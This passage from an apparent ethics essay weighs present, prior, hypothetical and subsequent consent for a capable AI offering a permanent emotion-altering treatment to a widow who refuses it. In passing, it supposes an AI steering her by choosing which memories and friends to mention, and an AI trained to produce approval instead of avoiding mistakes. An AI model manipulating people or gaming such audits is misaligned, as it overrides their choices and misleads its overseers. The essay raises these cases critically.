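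The test of present consent rules out the treatment. Ruth is informed and capable, the decision concerns her own mind, and nobody else is in danger. The AI can still help in ways she accepts, such as ringing her niece or finding her a lift to choir practice.

The result of a hypothetical consent test depends on the conditions we imagine. Ruth already has the relevant information, so asking what she would choose if informed changes nothing. If the AI argues that she would agree if she were rational, because a rational person wouldn't choose pointless suffering, it has decided for her that her suffering is pointless. Enoch would ask how she regards her own refusal. If she is only afraid of medical procedures and wishes she weren't, the treatment might fit her deeper values. If she thinks that missing her husband is part of loving him, the treatment would alienate her from something central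 to her life. In both cases she is awake and has refused, so hypothetical consent can't replace her decision.

**An earlier request.** Suppose that ten years ago Ruth asked the AI to give her this treatment if she was ever lonely for more than a year, even if she then refused. The request is quite specific, but Ruth hadn't lost her husband when she made it, and she can now explain why she sees loneliness differently. On Franklin-Hall's account she is answerable for the change, so her present values should count. Dougherty would add that her refusal is well-formed. The old request gives the AI a good reason to mention the treatment, but not to go ahead with it.

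The case would be harder if she had been describing a recurring depression, during which she always refuses help and later regrets refusing. Her request would then look much more like a self-binding directive for bipolar disorder. Even so, it would be a much stronger reason to give her a treatment that wears off when the episode ends than one that changes her for life.

Suppose the AI can predict Ruth's choices far more accurately than relatives or today's language models could, and it is 90% sure that she would agree if she thought about it for a month. That prediction is still a better reason to ask her again in a month than to treat her today. Among 100 people like Ruth, waiting would leave 90 of them lonely for a month longer than necessary, while treating them all immediately would permanently change 10 who would have kept refusing. If the AI were even more certain, treating her now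 would be less risky, but the AI could also be more confident that she would soon agree for herself.

This argument is weaker if waiting is dangerous, for instance if Ruth might kill herself within the month. The argument also assumes the AI is predicting what she would conclude by herself. An AI that talks to her every day could make its prediction come true by choosing which memories to bring up and which of her friends to mention.

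Finally, suppose the AI knows that Ruth will thank it. The treatment removes the feeling that would have given her most reason to object, and we can assume she would be grateful whether or not it suited her earlier values. Her thanks would then not show whether it did. She might be just as grateful if the AI had left her mind alone and found her two good friends.

This gratitude is harder to dismiss than that of someone made docile by a drug, because Ruth can still reason as well as before. A test that looked only for damage to her reasoning would accept her approval. But she has lost a feeling through which she knew how much other people mattered to her. Similarly, someone who can no longer feel pain may reason well about burns, yet be a poor judge of how much it matters to avoid them. Ruth's being happier now may be what counts, but that would show that the change was good for her, not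 that the AI helped her on her own terms.

An AI could not justify treating Ruth by counting three answers in favour and only one against. She asked for the treatment once, but the AI only predicts that she would agree to it again on reflection and will be glad of it, and the same mistake about her could have affected both predictions. Even if all three answers were correct, they would mainly be evidence that the treatment suits her. The hospital staff in the earlier example could also be quite sure that an operation suited their misinformed patient, and they still couldn't strap him down.

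### What each test requires of a capable AI

| Test | What the AI must know | How it can influence the answer | Whether it can correct a mistake | Who has the last say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present consent | What she says now, and whether she understands the choice | By what it tells her and how it persuades her | Usually after a wrong refusal, because she can change her mind; not after agreement to something permanent | She does |
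| Prior consent | What she asked for, and whether she meant it for this situation | By helping to write the request or deciding when it applies | Only if she can cancel or the act is reversible | Her earlier self |
| Hypothetical consent | What she would say, and under which conditions | By choosing the conditions | Hard, since she may never give an answer that shows the mistake | The AI, in practice |
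| Subsequent consent | What she will think afterwards, and why | By changing her through the intervention itself | Too late for her if the act is permanent, though the next person may benefit | The AI, until it has acted |

A more capable AI would generally know more, which would remove some of the problems with hypothetical and subsequent consent. It could predict Ruth's answer more accurately than her niece could. But the same abilities would presumably help it persuade her, so its predictions and her approval could become less independent of its own goals as it improved. A doctor who sees her twice a year has much less opportunity to persuade her.

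Present consent has this problem too, since a sufficiently persuasive AI might obtain almost any answer. But the problem probably affects agreement more than refusal. If the AI wants to treat Ruth, its persuasion may be the reason she says yes, whereas a refusal despite everything it has told her is more likely to be her own answer. This is another reason, besides Sun's argument from moral risk, to set a higher standard for accepting a yes than for accepting a no. It wouldn't apply if the AI benefited from her refusal, for example because the company that runs it would have to pay for the treatment.

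### Combining the tests

No test is a good guide in every situation, but each might have a limited use. An AI could treat a present refusal as a veto, follow a decision process that people agreed to in advance, use hypothetical consent only for people it cannot ask, and find its mistakes by checking whether people later approve of what it did.

The main objection to treating present refusal as a veto is that withholding help can do harm. Askell and colleagues insist that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, and a capable AI could relieve a great deal of suffering. Suppose that 1,000 people like Ruth refuse the treatment, but it would have suited the values of 700 of them. A veto would leave those 700 lonely, perhaps for decades, so it has victims even if it seems cautious.

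The AI can reduce the loss without overriding anyone. It could offer Ruth a version that suppresses her loneliness for a week and then wears off. She could then judge the treatment with her original feelings restored, knowing what both conditions were like. Her approval would be much better evidence than gratitude that a permanent change had produced. But she would have to agree to the trial, and some people who would have loved the result would refuse. It seems right to accept this, because an AI allowed to overrule the 1,000 whenever it expects to benefit 700 gives the other 300 no protection.

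A veto without exceptions is harder to defend when someone tries to kill himself during a psychotic episode. Few people would want an AI to do nothing because he told it to go away. The exception has to depend on whether he is informed and capable of deciding, but an AI that judges this itself can override any refusal by finding a fault in it. When there is time, someone else should judge, as Dutch courts do when they decide whether to authorise treatment under a self-binding directive. In an emergency, the AI could take the least drastic step that keeps him alive, such as calling for help, and leave decisions with longer-lasting effects to others.

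The AI must also limit how often it asks again. If it raises the treatment every morning, Ruth may eventually agree just to stop being asked.

Ruth can't foresee every kind of help a capable AI might offer, but she could give prior consent to the process it uses to decide. She might choose which subjects it may raise, how often it may return to them, and who should judge whether she is ill. She might also require it to try reversible measures first. This takes less foresight than consenting to each treatment in advance, and she can change the arrangement when she sees how it works.

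Soares's argument about small steps is the strongest objection. Someone could approve of the process, and of every change it led to, and still become a person she would once have been horrified to imagine. Consent to a process may then be little better than Gerald Dworkin's blank check. Requiring her to renew the agreement each year might not help, because after a year of gradual changes she might renew it gladly.

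It would help if someone independent of the AI regularly showed her how far she had moved from what she said she wanted at the start. This reviewer shouldn't be able to undo the changes merely because her earlier self would have disliked them, or the young woman who reasoned her way out of a cult would have to go back. So the comparison can only give her a chance to object. It won't protect her if the changes have made her indifferent to what she lost. That is a good reason to require specific consent for interventions like Ruth's treatment, and not to let any general agreement cover them.

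When an AI cannot ask someone for consent, for example because she is unconscious, it has to rely on hypothetical consent and act on its best guess about what she would want. Where it can, it should choose measures that keep her alive and leave other decisions open until she wakes. Vallentyne and Enoch would allow a doctor to do roughly the same.

The objection is that many people will never be able to answer. Small children may have an opinion later, but a person with advanced dementia may not, and future generations can't object to a decision that shapes which values they will have. An AI relying on hypothetical consent would have the most freedom over the people least able to correct it. It might also decide that Ruth can't be asked because she still doesn't understand how good the treatment is, but it must not treat failing to persuade someone as being unable to ask them.

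For permanent changes to people who can't answer, it therefore seems better for the AI to advise relatives, doctors or courts than to decide alone. Relatives often guess wrong about what the person would want, and the AI might be right more often. But different families make different mistakes, whereas one system that serves millions of people could make the same mistake about every unusual person among them.

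Later approval can serve as an audit. Once the AI's help is over, the developers, or preferably somebody independent of them, ask people about it and use the answers to look for mistakes, without treating approval as proof that the AI was entitled to act. What people know when they answer makes a considerable difference. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) analysed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 participants to study how people turn to language models as authorities on subjective personal questions, such as whether to stay in a relationship. The participants often hadn't realised that they used the models this way, and they expressed dissatisfaction with doing so after seeing the analysis.

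The sample was only 52people, all willing to hand over their chat histories, so it can't show how common such dissatisfaction is. But it suggests a practical way to check whether people endorse their reliance when they reflect on it, by showing them what they have been doing and asking. An audit of satisfaction alone could easily miss the problem.

The strongest objection to an audit is that it is least reliable in the cases where it matters most. Everyone who received Ruth's treatment might approve, including those whom the AI should have left alone. If developers train the AI on the results, they give it a reason to produce approval instead of avoiding mistakes, as happens when they train on ordinary user ratings. They could keep the audit out of training, but any later change they make in response to it will still favour systems that do well on it.

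The audit should also include people whose refusals the AI respected, since otherwise nobody will learn what people lose by having a veto. If many of them say a few years later that they wish they had tried the treatment, the AI can tell the next person so that she can consider it when she decides, but their regret doesn't entitle the AI to ignore her refusal.
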